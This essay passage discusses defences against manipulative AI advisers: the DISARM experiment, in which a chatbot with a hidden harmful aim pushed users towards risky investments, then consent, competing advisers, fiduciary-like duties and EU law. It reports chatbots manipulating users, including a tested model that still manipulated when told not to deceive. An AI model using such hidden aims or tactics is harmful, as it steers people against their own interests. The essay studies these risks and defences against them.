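Pointing out particular tricks during a conversation may protect people better than a general warning. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing people who asked about money towards risky investments. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that it could be manipulative. DISARM also labelled manipulative replies, and users could click to see which phrase used a tactic and what hidden aim it might serve.

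People without DISARM moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the chatbot was promoting, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with it also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, though their willingness to follow its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics did.

The interface combined a warning, labels and explanations, so we can't tell which of them protected people. Users confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages and offered no resistance in about 40%. Some of the protection may therefore come from users discounting what the chatbot says without telling it so.

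The labels were reliable because the chatbot planned each tactic before using it, and DISARM could read the plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. This makes DISARM hard to use where people need it most, because an outside group that wanted to protect users from a chatbot's company would normally see only the text. A company that can read its own chatbot's plans could block manipulative replies instead of labelling them, as Smith and colleagues suggest.

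DISARM weakens both the chatbot's predictions and its means of influence, since flattery may not work as predicted once people recognise it as a tactic. A more capable agent might use tactics that aren't on any list, or influence people by choosing which true facts to share, which leaves nothing obvious to label. People may also stop noticing warnings they see every day. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosing an adviser's bias made people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

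### Asking for consent

People can also limit how an agent influences them by agreeing on which methods it may use. Another reader of *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will* imagined a version of Petrov who thinks of himself as a nihilist and wants as many people as possible to die. A clairvoyant suspects that he is wrong about his own values and invites him to an open-ended conversation. They agree that it is fair for the clairvoyant to ask how Petrov feels about imaginary situations, but not to shame him with insults. The clairvoyant follows these rules and talks him out of reporting an attack, which is the result the clairvoyant had wanted from the start.

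This seems much better than secretly changing his breakfast, although the clairvoyant has the same aim and may be just as certain of success. But it requires Petrov to agree to talk. The reader then imagined that he refuses to listen to anyone. In that case, the clairvoyant can either serve the porridge without permission or respect his choice and let the war begin.

Consent given at one time can also conflict with consent given at another. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She has consented to both the refusal and the order, so the assistant has to decide which instruction to follow.

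A person's consent may mean less when the agent asking for it is much more capable than they are, because the agent may be able to predict whether they will agree. If Alice would agree to a request after one honest description and refuse it after another, an assistant that can predict this can get her permission by choosing the first description. Her consent protects her better if someone else describes the choice or if she can easily withdraw it later.

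### Rival advisers

Competition weakens the third link, because an agent that controls only part of someone's options or information has less influence over them. In the pricing example, knowing what Cara would pay became worthless once there was a second seller. Likewise, the prosecutor who wanted convictions may gain nothing from their knowledge if there is a second source of evidence.

The prosecutor's best investigation incriminated 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and the judge convicted all 60. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order tests. A test that reveals the truth about those 60 would free the 30 innocent people. The lawyer can do better with a test that proves the guilt of one defendant. The chance that each of the others is guilty then drops just below half, to 29 in 59, so the judge acquits all 59.

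But the prosecutor can then order a test that reveals the truth about those 59. The defence gains by revealing the truth whenever the judge convicts a group that includes innocent people, and the prosecutor gains by revealing it whenever she acquits a group that includes guilty people. If both can keep ordering tests, neither has a reason to stop until the judge knows whether each defendant is guilty.

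Consulting two competing advisers works when they want opposite things, either can reveal the truth, and the listener understands the results. Two shoe shops that both earn more on blue shoes may both recommend them. Two chatbots trained on similar ratings may flatter people in similar ways. If the subject is too difficult for the listener, the more convincing adviser may win instead of the one who is right. Adding advisers then helps only if the listener can check some of what they say.

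### Duties like a doctor's

A doctor often knows a patient's fears, controls which drugs the patient can get, and can predict what will persuade them. We accept this influence partly because doctors have a duty to use what they know for the patient's benefit. The duty also forbids some ways of pursuing that benefit. An AI adviser could have a similar duty to its user, even when its developer would earn more if the adviser put something else first.

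Developers can write part of this duty into a model's instructions, which seems to help but doesn't solve the problem. Such instructions made DeepSeek-V3.2 less manipulative in Yue and colleagues' tests, but Gemini 3 Pro still used some manipulative language when told not to deceive anyone.

Doctors' duties also work because other people can enforce them. A patient can ask for a second opinion, and another doctor can read the notes and judge whether the first gave bad advice. If an AI knows far more than any human expert, it might be that only another AI can check its advice, and people would then need a reason to trust the second AI.

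A duty to act in someone's interests doesn't determine which changes to those interests are acceptable, so an AI with such a duty would still have to decide whether to encourage Derek to write poetry. Byrnes makes a similar point about blame. We can justify blaming people as a way to give them incentives to behave well, but this justification takes their goals as given, so we can't use it to decide which ways of changing those goals are acceptable.

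### Laws against manipulation

The EU's AI Act penalizes some uses of influence. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This ban applies only if the technique noticeably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

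The chatbot that steered people towards risky investments could meet these conditions if someone used it outside an experiment. A program that talked people into buying blue shoes probably wouldn't, because the harm is too small. No single user in the eight-week trial of covert argument could show significant harm from so slight a change of opinion either, even if the same shift across a whole country decided an election.

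Regulators would also have to show what people would otherwise have decided. They can rarely show this for one person, and showing it for a group would require data from randomized tests, which the company would usually hold. DISARM's unsuccessful classifier suggests that experts with only transcripts would often disagree about which replies were manipulative.

The word "purposefully" creates another gap in the ban. A recommender that radicalizes users as a side effect of holding their interest may not be using a purposefully manipulative technique, so the ban could miss it, as path-specific objectives do.

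The law works mainly by giving companies a reason to cut the fourth and fifth links, the aim and the action. This works only if they can control what they build. If a company can't tell that its system is manipulating people, or can't stop it, a fine may encourage more testing but won't prevent the harm. A system that talked to most of the public could also influence the voters and officials who decide what the law forbids.
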